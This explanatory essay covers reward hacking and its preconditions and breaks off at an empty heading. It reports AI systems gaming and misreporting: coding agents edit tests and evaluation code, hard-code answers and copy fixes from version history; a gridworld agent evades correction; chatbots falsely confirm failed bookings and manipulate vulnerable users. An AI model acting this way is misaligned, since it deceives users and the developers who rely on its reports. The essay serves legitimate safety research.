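# Preconditions for reward hacking: sustained control over a reward proxy and repeated environment interaction

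## What reward hacking is and which preconditions are in question

Reward hacking occurs when an AI system scores highly on the measure its developers use to reward it without doing what they wanted the measure to capture. The term belongs to reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward and gradually shifts towards the actions that earned more. In a well-known case from 2016, an OpenAI program learning the boat-racing game CoastRunners collected points by looping through the same three targets instead of finishing the race.

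Developers want to know which conditions reward hacking requires. The two main candidates are lasting control by the system over its own score and many rounds of interaction with its environment. Removing a required condition would prevent hacking, but removing one that only makes hacking more likely would lower the rate without ruling it out.

### A coding agent and its tests

A coding agent is a language model with software that lets it read and edit files and run commands. Companies train such agents on bugs from real projects. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes how Alibaba's Qwen developers build these tasks. An automated pipeline takes a change that programmers made on GitHub to resolve a reported issue, separates the fix from the tests that came with it, and restores the code to its broken state. The agent receives the broken code and a description of the issue.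 A script then runs the tests on the agent's work and returns pass or fail, which is the reward. The pipeline requires every script to return fail on the broken code and pass on the programmers' fix.

Suppose the issue is that a calendar function returns 28 days for February in every year. The tests call the function for 2023, 2024 and 2025 and pass if it returns 28, 29 and 28. A genuine fix implements the leap-year rule.

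The agent's *policy* is the rule that turns what it has observed into actions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, defines it as a function from each state of the environment to a probability distribution over actions. In a coding agent the policy is the neural network, and its actions are the text and commands it produces. An *episode* is one complete attempt at the bug, from the issue to the verdict. A *rollout* is one sampled attempt that the training algorithm uses to compute an update. Because the policy supplies probabilities, eight rollouts on the same bug can go eight different ways. The *return*, in the definition of *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025), is the discounted sum of the rewards from a given step to the end of the episode. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return from the start:

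$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}\, r(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

Here $r(s_t,a_t)$ is the reward for action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, $T$ is the number of steps, and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The leap-year task gives a reward only once, at the end. With $\gamma$ at 1, which Lambert describes as usual when training language models on human feedback, the return equals that reward, which is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.

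The developers want a function that works for every year and breaks nothing else. That goal, written as a reward function, is the *true reward*, and usually nobody can measure it directly. The test verdict is a *proxy reward*, a measurable score that stands in for it. The Qwen Team points out that the gap between the two begins before anyone writes a test, since the purpose of a code change may depend on offline discussions, project conventions or the maintainers' expectations. A proxy can therefore fail a correct repair (a false negative) or pass a wrong one (a false positive).

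A training update makes rewarded behaviour more likely in a quite mechanical way. REINFORCE, one of the earliest algorithms of this type, estimates the direction

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t}(G_t-b)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\right]$$

and moves the network's parameters $\theta$ a small step along it. The gradient on the right points towards parameters that make action $a_t$ more probable. The bracket, the return $G_t$ minus a baseline $b$, sets the size and sign of the push, so that, in the summary of *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), actions that lead to high returns gain probability and actions that lead to low returns lose it. Say that two of eight rollouts pass, one with a real leap-year rule and one with a trick. A common variant that Lambert describes takes as each rollout's baseline the average reward of the other seven. Both passing rollouts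 then get a weight of 1 − 1/7, about 0.86, and each failing rollout gets 0 − 2/7, about −0.29. The trick and the real repair receive the same weight, because nothing in the formula depends on how a rollout earned its reward.

### Gaming and tampering

The agent could get that undeserved pass in two different ways. It could write a function that returns 29 for the year 2024 and 28 for every other year. The tests would run as intended and the function would pass them all, but it would give the wrong answer for 2028. Or the agent could open the test file and change the expected value for 2024 from 29 to 28, so that the original broken code passes.

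*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) calls the first *reward gaming*, the exploitation of a flaw in the reward function, and the second *reward tampering*, interference with the process that computes the reward. Both count as reward hacking. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) makes the same distinction and leaves gaming out of its analysis of tampering. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Adding 2028 and 2100 to the tests makes the hard-coded function fail, but it doesn't stop an agent that can rewrite the test file. Locking the file prevents that rewriting, though the agent can still hard-code answers to the existing tests.

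Some exploits are harder to classify as tampering or gaming. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) lists programs that exit early with a success status among the known hacks. This is tampering because the scoring process ends before it has checked anything, even though no test file changes. The paper itself studies agents that search a project's version history for the fix its programmers later made. The copied fix may be good code, but copying it defeats the purpose of the reward, because the agent's developers wanted to train an agent that can solve the bug. This is gaming because the tests run unaltered. The flaw is that the verdict depends only on the final code, not on where it came from.

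The Qwen Team defines hacking more narrowly, as a special case of false positives in which the agent actively exploits leaked information. It separates these from false positives that arise passively because the tests check too little. This distinction helps with diagnosis, but the training update reinforces a wrong answer that passes by luck as readily as one that passes by deliberate exploitation. It therefore makes sense to define hacking by what the agent's behaviour achieves, regardless of intention.

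Agents show both gaming and tampering in practice. An automated review of rollouts from one Qwen model found overfitting to visible tests in 30% of them, tampering with the evaluation software in about 8%, and tampering with the tests' expected results in about 4%. The model passed 60% of the time overall, but only 52% of the time when it overfitted, 41% when it tampered with the software, and 47% when it tampered with expected results. Rollouts that retrieved an existing solution, also about 4% of the total, passed 72% of the time. The Qwen Team had already closed several known leaks, and it interprets the low pass rates as a sign that these fixes worked. That may be right, but the figures are correlations, and problem difficulty could also explain them. Gui found that agents attempt shortcuts mostly on hard problems, which have low pass rates anyway.

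### What an agent can control

To game a reward, an agent needs control only over the behaviour that the developers measure, and every agent has that control. A coding agent, for example, chooses the code it submits, and it could not learn from a reward that did not depend on that choice.

An agent may go further and gain control over the process that measures its reward. Leike and colleagues list the parts with which an agent might interfere: the observations from which a reward model computes the reward, the code that implements the model, and the machine register that holds the result. Everitt and colleagues distinguish changing the reward function from changing the information that reaches it. The coding agent would do the first by rewriting a test and the second by falsifying a log file that the test script reads. Such access can also arise in unexpected ways. Because of a bug in Super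 Mario World, certain sequences of moves inside the game make the console execute arbitrary code, so a player could in theory program a higher score directly. *REALab* (2020), which introduced a framework for studying tampering, points out that the usual formulations of reinforcement learning assume that agents cannot influence their feedback.

An agent may also influence the people or data from which developers learn the proxy. In one experiment, the Qwen Team took records of software engineers working with a coding assistant, had a language model label each of the engineers' replies as positive, neutral or negative, and then trained on those labels. After the opening request, 20% of replies were negative and only 3.5% were positive. An assistant that concealed its failures well could avoid some of the negative labels without writing better code. Ward, Everitt and colleagues, in a post on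 causal models of incentives, describe the same problem with human raters, who may approve a credible summary that leaves out the key points. They add that a recommender system can change a user's mood or preferences. Fooling a rater with one polished answer is closer to gaming, while changing what the rater prefers, and so what the reward model later learns, is tampering.

All of this falls within the *reward channel*, meaning everything between the agent's behaviour and the reward it receives: sensors, tests, judges, code, human raters and stored scores.

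### Where repetition comes in

Repeated interaction most often means repeated training episodes. Lambert describes the basic training cycle for reasoning models as sampling several answers to each of many questions, updating the policy towards the correct ones, and repeating this with the same questions. This kind of reinforcement learning can take hundreds or thousands of passes over a few problems, whereas tuning a model on example answers usually takes one or two passes over the data. The policy may find an exploit by chance on any pass, and rewarding that exploit makes further exploits more likely.

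An agent can also interact with its environment repeatedly within a single episode. In the coding-agent loop that Gui describes, the model reads the history and replies. If the reply contains a command, the surrounding software executes it, adds the output to the history and calls the model again. The task ends when the model replies without a command. An agent with access to some tests can therefore run them, read which ones failed, adjust the code and try again many times. The model's parameters stay fixed throughout, so what the agent finds out is kept only in the history and is lost with it, unless a later training update reinforces the rollout.

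Developers add an outer loop in which they train a model in many rounds, compare versions, decide which to keep, and repair the proxy when they notice an exploit. During one Qwen training run, a monitor penalised suspicious rollouts. After each interval of training, an automated reviewer checked fresh rollouts for new shortcuts, and the team added recurring ones to the monitor before the next round. Repairs remove exploits, but a developer who keeps the version with the highest test score may be keeping the one that hacks best, even if no version learned anything from the comparison. An experiment that limits training episodes does not limit the other two loops.

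### Four candidate conditions

Four conditions are plausible prerequisites for reward hacking, but each is a hypothesis that still needs testing.

1. **An exploitable flaw.** Some behaviour within the agent's reach earns proxy reward that it does not deserve. (A proxy is "unhackable", roughly, if no change of policy that raises its expected return can lower the true one.)
2. **Influence over the reward channel.** The agent can affect what the channel reports.
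3. **Influence that lasts long enough to pay.** If the grader restores the original test files before the final run, the agent's edits to them have come and gone for nothing.
4. **Enough interaction to find the exploit and reinforce it.** If none of the rollouts contains the leap-year trick, no update can strengthen it.

The second condition is either nearly trivial or false, depending on what "influence" means. If it includes submitting the code that the tests will score, every agent that learns from reward has it. If it means the power to alter the scoring, the condition is false, because hard-coding the year 2024 is reward hacking that doesn't need that power. Tampering does need it, and REALab states that tampering can occur only when agents can influence their own feedback mechanisms. The fourth condition is also ambiguous. Models trained on similar proxies can exploit a new one at the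 first attempt, so any repetition required may be across a model's whole history rather than within the task at hand.

A condition is *necessary* if hacking never occurs without it, so a single case of hacking in its absence refutes the claim. A condition is *sufficient* if hacking always follows from it, so a single case where it holds and no hacking occurs refutes the claim. A *risk factor* only changes how often hacking happens. Permission to edit the test file is necessary for the exploit that edits the file, but it is a risk factor for reward hacking in general. It isn't necessary for reward hacking, because an agent can pass the tests with a hard-coded function instead, and it isn't sufficient, because the agent may never try to edit the file or the grader may restore it.

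Causal analysis has the same asymmetry. Everitt and colleagues draw diagrams in which arrows run from an agent's decisions through parts of its environment to its reward. They call tampering with a part an instrumental goal, or a means to reward, if the agent can cause the change and the change increases the reward it observes. The diagram can be used to rule out this goal if no path of arrows runs from a decision through that part to the reward, but a path shows only that the goal is possible.

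Whether a condition looks necessary also depends on what counts as hacking. Gui removed all later commits from the version history, blocked the network and allowed only read access. Nearly every model still searched for the answer at some point, though there was none to find. If an attempt counts as hacking, access to an answer is not necessary. But the definitions above require the model to gain undeserved reward, and these searches gained none, so they show only how strongly the models are inclined to try.

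Experiments that test whether a condition is necessary also have a statistical limit. If developers remove one condition and see no hacking in 1,000 independent rollouts, the 95% binomial confidence interval still includes true rates up to about 0.3%. At that rate, a training run of 100,000 rollouts would contain about 300 exploits that the updates could reinforce.

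## Which flaws in a proxy reward can be exploited

A proxy reward can be wrong about every outcome and still be safe to train on. Suppose a script that scores code submissions mistakenly adds five points to each. Every score is wrong, but the submissions keep their order, so an agent still has to write better code to get a higher score. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives the general case, in which the proxy equals the true reward plus a constant. The constant raises each rollout's return and the baseline by the same amount, so it cancels in the REINFORCE update. The total offset must be the same for every complete attempt, though. If a developer adds a positive constant to every step of a task with no fixed length, the agent can raise its score by prolonging the task.

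A flaw becomes exploitable when it changes which behaviour scores higher.

### Unhackable proxies and the cleaning robot

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turned this idea into a definition. Write $J(\pi)$ for the expected true return of a policy $\pi$ and $\hat J(\pi)$ for its expected proxy return. The two rewards are *hackable*, relative to a given set of policies, if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

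$$\hat J(\pi')>\hat J(\pi)\quad\text{and}\quad J(\pi')<J(\pi).$$

Switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ then raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. If the set contains no such pair, the rewards are *unhackable*. The definition allows training to follow any sequence of policies in the set, because Skalse and colleagues consider reinforcement learning too unpredictable to rule any sequence out.

Their example is a robot that chooses which of three rooms to clean, an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and collects a reward for each. The true reward is 1 per room. A proxy that gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and 0 for the kitchen is unhackable. If one choice of rooms beats another on this proxy, it leads by at least 1, and counting the kitchen can reduce that lead by at most 1, so the choice with the higher proxy reward never has the lower true reward. A proxy that rewards only the attic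 is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone gets a higher proxy reward than cleaning the other two rooms (1 versus 0) but a lower true reward (1 versus 2).

Rounding can also make a proxy hackable. If the rooms are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that rewards each with 1 is unhackable. If the kitchen is instead worth 3, the same proxy is hackable, because it gives the attic and bedroom a combined reward of 2 and the kitchen only 1, although the attic and bedroom together are worth only 2.5. In this house, leaving out details is safe only if the omitted details together matter no more than any single detail the proxy keeps.

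An unhackable proxy guarantees only that true reward won't fall when the proxy rises. The definition allows true reward to stay the same, so a robot can still earn reward it doesn't deserve. Under the first proxy, for example, a robot that switches from the kitchen to the attic gains a point, although its work is equally useful to its owner.

### Why random choice makes nearly every proxy hackable

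The safe cases above also depend on the robot making no random choices. Suppose the robot tosses a coin each day to decide whether to clean the attic or nothing. It then averages 0.5 on both the first proxy and the true reward. A robot that always cleans only the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward. Switching from the kitchen to the coin toss raises the proxy and halves the true reward, so the first proxy becomes hackable once random choices are allowed.

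Skalse and colleagues proved that this happens in general. Their proof relies on the fact that a policy's expected return is linear in its *visit counts*, the expected number of times it takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted:

$$J(\pi)=\sum_{s,a}R(s,a)\,F^{\pi}(s,a)$$

Here $R(s,a)$ is the reward and $F^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the visit count. Each policy is therefore a point in a space of visit counts, and each reward function gives the direction in which return rises fastest. Unless the proxy's direction and the true reward's direction coincide, some small moves make an angle of less than 90 degrees with the first and more than 90 degrees with the second. Such a move raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. An agent that can slightly adjust all its action probabilities can make one.

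Two rewards are unhackable over all stochastic policies only if they rank every policy identically or one of them is constant, meaning that every policy earns the same return under it. (The paper's abstract mentions only the constant case, but the theorem allows both.) The same condition applies if we consider only policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy, or only nearly deterministic policies, because both sets still contain policies that can be changed slightly in every direction.

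A finite set of policies removes that room. If we gradually rotate the direction of the true reward and stop when two policies it ranked differently first tie, we get a proxy that loses a distinction without reversing one. Such a proxy exists for almost any finite set, including the set of all deterministic policies in a finite environment, which is why the robot without a coin could have one. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds the condition, omitted from the original theorem, that the visit counts must not all lie on a single line. Along a line, a reward function can only rank the policies in one order, rank them in the reverse order or make them all equal, so there is no intermediate ranking to stop at.

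The finite case gives developers limited reassurance, because constructing a safe proxy this way requires the true ranking of the policies, and a developer with that ranking would hardly need a proxy. The finite case also fits language models poorly, since they sample their outputs at random and training adjusts the probabilities in small steps.

Almost every test suite and reward model is hackable by this standard, so the standard cannot distinguish the proxies that agents actually hack from the rest. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. Their definition also counts reversals that no training run would encounter. For example, a dish-washing robot could in principle solve climate change and earn no reward from its proxy, but that is no reason to distrust the proxy.

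For pass/fail tests, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derived the condition under which training turns a flaw into a loss. They assume a test that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones, and training that follows the exact gradient of the pass rate. Let $p$ be the share of answers that pass and $q$ the share of passing answers that are wrong, so that $p(1-q)$ is the share that are correct. The pass rate rises while correctness falls if and only if, at some moment,

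$$p\,\dot q>(1-q)\,\dot p,$$

where a dot marks a rate of change. The left side is the correctness lost as passing answers shift towards wrong ones, and the right side is the correctness gained as more answers pass. Suppose the pass rate rises from 40% to 50%. If the wrong share of passes rises from 10% to 20%, correct answers still increase, from 36% to 40% of the total. If the wrong share rises to 30%, they fall to 35%. The exploit becomes more common in both cases, but only in the second does it cost more than the training gained.

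### Hacking measured against a base policy

Developers usually choose a proxy that looks right for the behaviour they have in mind, even if it is not right everywhere. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) builds its definition of reward hacking on this practice. It starts from a *base policy*, such as ordinary human driving or a language model before reinforcement learning. A reward function counts as a proxy only if it correlates positively with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. The correlation requirement excludes targets such as the negative of the true reward, where bad results would be expected.

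In one traffic simulator, a few autonomous cars share the road with human drivers. The true reward is the negative of total commute time, and the proxy is average speed. In ordinary driving, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. But cars trained on average speed blocked the highway on-ramps, which sped up traffic on the highway while the drivers behind them waited indefinitely. The median true reward fell from −2,280 under the base policy to −57,380.

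*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes Laidlaw and colleagues' definition as less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues. Under Skalse and colleagues' definition, a test suite is hackable if it ranks any two policies in the opposite order from the true reward. Under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, a coding agent that hard-codes some answers but repairs more bugs overall than it did before training has not hacked its tests. This threshold suits a developer deciding whether training was worthwhile, but it is less useful for finding individual exploits, since each hard-coded answer still earned undeserved reward.

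The definition also leads to a guarantee. Let $r$ be the correlation, $\pi_0$ the base policy, and $\sigma$ and $\hat\sigma$ the standard deviations of the true and proxy rewards under it. With returns scaled to a discounted average per step, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

$$\frac{J(\pi)-J(\pi_0)}{\sigma}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{\hat J(\pi)-\hat J(\pi_0)}{\hat\sigma}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

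The chi-squared divergence $\chi^2$ measures how far the policy's mix of states and actions has moved from the base policy's. If the correlation $r$ is 0.6, the factor $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ is 0.8, so the bound guarantees a true improvement once the proxy has risen by more than $0.8\sqrt{\chi^2}$ standard deviations. A large gain in proxy reward is therefore probably a real improvement if the policy behaves much as it did before, but it may not be if the behaviour has changed a lot.

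Laidlaw and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty for this divergence from the proxy reward during training. With the penalty strength that worked best, the median true reward in the traffic simulator rose to −1,150, about twice as good as the base policy's. The penalty has to apply to the situations a policy reaches as well as to its individual actions. In a simulator of diabetes care, a policy that gave slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step led to glucose levels far outside the healthy range. Training there improved on the base policy when the penalty was based on the resulting states and actions, but not when it was based on differences in action probabilities.

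The definition does not account for states that the base policy never visits, because they contribute nothing to the correlation. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, point out that the true reward in those states can be arbitrarily bad without changing the correlation. The guarantee excludes policies that enter such states, so it covers an exploit only if the base policy already produces it with nonzero probability.

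### How far a policy moves, and in which direction

Wahi asks how much a limit on movement can achieve without assuming any correlation. Define the *gap* $g(\pi)=\hat J(\pi)-J(\pi)$ as the amount by which the proxy overstates a policy's true return. Measure the movement by KL divergence, the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_0)$ over the new policy's outputs, which is zero when the two policies are identical. If the proxy's error on individual outputs stays within a range of width $M$, then

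$$|g(\pi)-g(\pi_0)|\;\le\;M\sqrt{\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)}.$$

The proof uses the *total variation distance* between two policies, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of outputs. If a quantity has range $M$, its averages under the two policies differ by at most $M$ times this distance. Pinsker's inequality then bounds the distance by the square root of half the KL divergence.

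For a test that sometimes passes wrong answers but never fails right ones, the error is either 0 or 1, so $M=1$. At a KL divergence of 0.02, the gap can change by at most 0.1, or ten percentage points of the pass rate. At a KL divergence of 2, the bound is 1, which gives no guarantee because the gap can never exceed 1 anyway.

A policy that moves farther from the base policy is not necessarily more dangerous. Wahi's counterexample uses three outputs, each with a true reward of 0. The proxy gives the second output a reward of 1 by mistake and gives the others 0, so a policy's gap is the probability that it produces the second output. The base policy produces each output a third of the time. Wahi compares two classes of policies, each consisting of the base policy and one alternative.

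| Policy | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | KL from base | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.333 |
| Farther alternative | 0.700 | 0.150 | 0.150 | 0.280 | 0.150 |
| Nearer alternative | 0.333 | 0.400 | 0.267 | 0.013 | 0.400 |

The largest gap in the class with the farther alternative is 1/3, which comes from the base policy. The class with the nearer alternative reaches 0.4, although that alternative is only about a twentieth as far from the base policy, because it moves straight towards the error while the farther one moves away from it. The bound holds in both cases. It allows the nearer policy's gap to exceed the base policy's by up to 0.082, and the actual increase is 0.067. The true reward is zero throughout, so none of these policies leaves anyone worse off, and the example shows only that distance does not determine the size of the gap.

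Comparing two classes of policies is safe only if one contains the other. Adding policies to a class can never reduce its largest gap between proxy and true reward, but an agent with more policies available may still fail to find the one with the largest gap.

Experiments with language models show how much the direction of a flaw matters. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, using a checker that also accepted any answer containing a chosen word. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of checker errors, reports that after training the model got 85.6% of the sums right with a correct checker, 64.3% when the chosen word was "Certainly", and 0.6% when it was "python". The two flaws have the same form, but a model can open with "Certainly" and still do the arithmetic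 properly, whereas "python" led the model to write imitation code and invent its output. Some chosen phrases had little effect on training because the model seldom produced them at first and its answers were worse than average when it did.

The number of wrong answers a checker accepts is also a poor guide to how well training will go. Egashira and colleagues tested a checker that accepted answers within a margin on either side of the correct one, then removed the margin on one side. The second checker accepted strictly fewer wrong answers, but training with it went worse, apparently because its one-sided errors pushed the model towards consistently overestimating or underestimating.

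Errors that no behaviour can trigger tend to do much less damage. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, researchers flipped the rewards on a random 40% of questions, and a Qwen model still reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 75.9% without the flips. This tolerance depends on the model, since a Llama model in the same study collapsed when 30% were flipped. In another study, incomplete programming tests inflated the training reward without affecting accuracy on held-out problems. The share of wrong programs that passed did not grow over 800 training steps, so the policy had not learned to exploit the flaw in the tests.

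### Errors that are harmless or helpful

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, sort reward errors by their effect on training and find that some errors speed it up. In their simplest model, each output $y$ has its own score, called a logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. The logit changes at the rate

$$\pi(y)\,\bigl(\hat R(y)-\hat J(\pi)\bigr),$$

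the output's current probability times the amount by which its proxy reward exceeds the policy's average. A common output with a decent reward can therefore outgrow a rare output with an excellent one.

In an example from Shang and colleagues, the best output has a reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8, and all the others −1. The policy initially produces the mediocre output 10% of the time and the best output 0.1% of the time. The average reward is about −0.82, so the mediocre output's logit rises at a rate of 0.162 and the best output's at 0.0018, nearly ninety times more slowly. The policy concentrates its probability on the mediocre output, after which the average reward is close to 0.8 and learning almost stops. If the proxy instead wrongly gives the mediocre output −1, that output's logit no longer rises, and the policy moves directly towards the best output. Shang and colleagues prove that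 the time this error saves can be arbitrarily large if the best output is rare enough at the start.

This helpful proxy is hackable by Skalse and colleagues' definition, because it can rank two policies in the opposite order from the true reward. A policy that produces the best output 1% of the time and bad ones otherwise scores −0.98 on both the proxy and the true reward. A policy that always produces the mediocre output scores lower on the proxy, at −1, but much higher on the true reward, at 0.8. The reversal does no harm because training moves past it towards the best output.

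The same mechanism affects partial credit. Shang and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to satisfy two constraints at once, one of which might be to begin the response with a verb. When one constraint was much easier at the start of training, giving half a point for each could leave the model satisfying only the easy one, while rewarding it only for satisfying both could teach it both. For some other pairs of constraints, partial credit worked and all-or-nothing rewards failed.

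Errors are often harmless when the output's incorrect proxy reward is still below the policy's initial average, because the update generally lowers that output's probability whether its reward should have been −1 or −0.5. The exception is an output that deserved the highest reward, because the model then learns to avoid the best answer. An error that gives a bad output a middling reward can also do harm, because the policy may stall on that output just as it does on a mediocre one.

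Proxy errors on very improbable outputs are harmless for a limited time. Shang and colleagues prove that if the proxy and the true reward differ only on outputs that are rare enough at the start, training on either one produces nearly the same policy. Their proof assumes exact gradients, a single input and a simple type of policy. The starting probability it allows for these outputs shrinks exponentially with training time, so it can rule out some exploits in a short run that it cannot rule out in a long one.

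## How control over the reward channel creates an incentive, and why its duration matters

Even if a test suite scores every program correctly, an agent that can rewrite the suite can get undeserved reward. It can create a flaw in the proxy instead of having to find one. Whether it has an incentive to do so depends on how its actions lead to its reward, which Everitt and colleagues analyse with *causal influence diagrams*.

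### Tracing the paths from action to reward

A causal influence diagram shows the parts of a decision problem as shapes joined by arrows. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for its rewards, and circles for everything else that matters, such as the contents of a file. A solid arrow means one thing can affect another. A dotted arrow into a square marks information the agent has when it decides. The arrows never form a loop, so a file that changes over time appears as a separate circle at each step. Each circle also has probabilities for its possible values, given the values of whatever points to it.

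In the leap-year task, the coding agent's decision is an edit and its reward is the verdict. Suppose the test script runs the calendar function, records the answers in a log, and compares the log with the expected values in the test file. The developers have one path in mind:

$$\text{edit}\to\text{function}\to\text{log}\to\text{verdict}$$

If the agent can write to the test file, it has a second path to the verdict. It can edit the expected values and bypass the function being tested, which is tampering with the reward function. If the agent can write to the log, it has a third path. It can change the verdict by editing the log, which is tampering with the reward function's inputs.

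Everitt and colleagues write the reward that the agent observes at step $t$ as $R(S_t;\Theta_t)$, where $S_t$ is the state of the world, including the code, and $\Theta_t$ is the reward function at that step. The intended reward applies a different function, $\Theta_*$, to the same state. An agent can raise its observed reward by improving the state or by changing the function, and a one-point gain counts the same either way.

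Tampering means breaking a condition that developers rely on to keep the reward function close to the one they intend, such as the agent leaving the test file alone. The diagram alone does not show which changes count as tampering, because the same edit would have been part of the task if the issue had asked the agent to correct a mistaken test.

### Rocks, diamonds and a taped-over lens

Everitt and colleagues illustrate both kinds of tampering in a small simulated grid, where an agent pushes diamonds and rocks into a goal area. The designers want only diamonds, so the intended reward at each step is the number of diamonds in the goal area minus the number of rocks. The agent observes

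$$R_t=\theta_{\text{diamond}}\times(\text{diamonds})+\theta_{\text{rock}}\times(\text{rocks}),$$

where each $\theta$ is a setting of either 1 or −1. At the start the settings wrongly favour rocks. One square of the grid represents the user, who corrects both settings if the agent crosses it. Two other squares represent the settings themselves, and stepping on one of them flips it.

The best policy for an agent that maximises observed reward is to set the reward for both diamonds and rocks to 1 and collect everything. With one diamond and two rocks in the goal area, it observes a reward of 3 at every step, while the intended reward is −1. The agent also has a reason to walk around the user, because a correction would cut the observed reward to −1. Avoiding a correction is also tampering, even though the agent changes nothing.

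In a second version of the grid, the agent sees only four nearby squares, and the reward depends on how many diamonds appear in its view of the goal area. The agent can add a fake diamond to its view by visiting a particular square, like taping a small picture to a camera lens. It earns the most by filling its view with fakes and then walking to the goal area. The fakes don't change the rule for counting diamonds, but they make the rule's input false.

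This trick also stops the agent from seeing where the real objects are, because it looks through the same lens. Everitt and colleagues point out that this drawback disappears if the agent and the reward function have separate sensors. A coding agent usually has that advantage. After falsifying a log that the test script reads, it can still open the code and see what the function does.

### When a path gives a reason to tamper

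Even when such a path exists, an agent gains by tampering only if the change raises the reward it observes. If an agent has already written a correct leap-year rule, changing the test's expected value for 2024 from 29 to 28 would make its code fail, so it has a reason to leave the test alone. An agent whose code still returns 28 has a reason to make that change, because its code would then pass, although the diagram is identical for both agents. If a reward function already gives every outcome the maximum reward, no agent can gain by changing it.

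The incentive depends on the task and the reward, so it can exist even if the agent has never noticed it. Everitt and colleagues expect it to matter mainly for systems capable enough to act on it. Their analysis assumes that the agent acts in the same environment that computes its reward, as a coding agent does when it shares a file system with its tests. They leave to later work the case where an agent is trained in one environment and used in another. Most of their paper is about how to design agents that lack the incentive, for example by having them judge future outcomes with their present reward function.

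### Paths that run through people

An agent can also affect its reward by influencing human raters. Ward and colleagues observe that people must see a system's behaviour before they can evaluate it, so the behaviour can influence them as well as inform them. The agent's decision can change a rater's mood, beliefs or preferences, which in turn change the feedback. Longer interactions strengthen this effect, but the incentive to influence raters exists even when the agent acts only once.

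Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. They started with a safety-trained version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. In each round they collected conversations, updated the chatbot towards those with good ratings and away from those with bad ratings, and used the new chatbot for the next round. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

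In one setting, a user wanted to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Users tended to give poor ratings when the chatbot mentioned the error. The chatbot learned to say that the booking had gone through, or to ask whether the user was sure about going to New York in this weather. The false confirmation exploits the user's inability to see the error, without changing the standards the user applies when rating.

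Another setting comes closer to tampering with the reward function. Users asked whether they should try something harmful, such as smoking, and the simulation gave those who went ahead a pleasant experience that raised their later ratings. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks, which made users more likely to go ahead and then rate it well. It gained by changing the people who rated it rather than by giving better advice, two effects that ordinary feedback mixes together. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this setup is unrealistic.

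A chatbot that has information about its rater can also use such a path selectively. In a therapy setting, Williams and colleagues made only 2% of users likely to reward encouragement of their harmful plans, and wrote hints of gullibility or dependence into those users' profiles. The chatbot learned to encourage these users and to give nearly everyone else appropriate advice. It still did so when the profiles did not describe the users as gullible. In a causal influence diagram, a dotted arrow runs from the profile to the decision. Paid annotators are harder to target, since a model usually has no information about the individual who will rate it and can use only tactics that work on annotators on average.

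The therapy conversations lasted a single turn, so the model was rewarded for manipulation immediately. Williams and colleagues also tried horizons of up to ten steps and saw no significant increase in harm compared with one or two steps, which they attribute to unstable training.

Influence over a rater can also outlast the conversation. Developers often train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers, then use it to score millions of new ones. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) studied what happens when the model that developers are about to train writes the answers in those pairs. They prepared a Qwen model to respond to prompts containing "can you" with either a good answer that mentioned "AI" or a poorer one that did not. GPT-4.1, standing in for human annotators, then ranked the answers by helpfulness and harmlessness.

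In 41.21% of the resulting pairs, the preferred answer contained the keyword "AI" and the rejected one did not, while the reverse occurred in 0.12%. A survey of people found a similar imbalance. When two answers had similar content, GPT-4.1 chose the one without "AI" 79.4% of the time, so it did not favor the word itself. The reward model learned to favor it, scoring the answer with the keyword higher in 76.9% of such pairs. Reinforcement learning against this reward model raised the share of answers containing "AI" from 19.4% to 100%.

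The Qwen model had no incentive to bring this about, since Hahm and colleagues built the link between quality and keyword into it. The experiment shows that an agent's answers can shape the reward model's parameters once and thereby affect every score that the reward model later gives.

### Tampering that costs nothing

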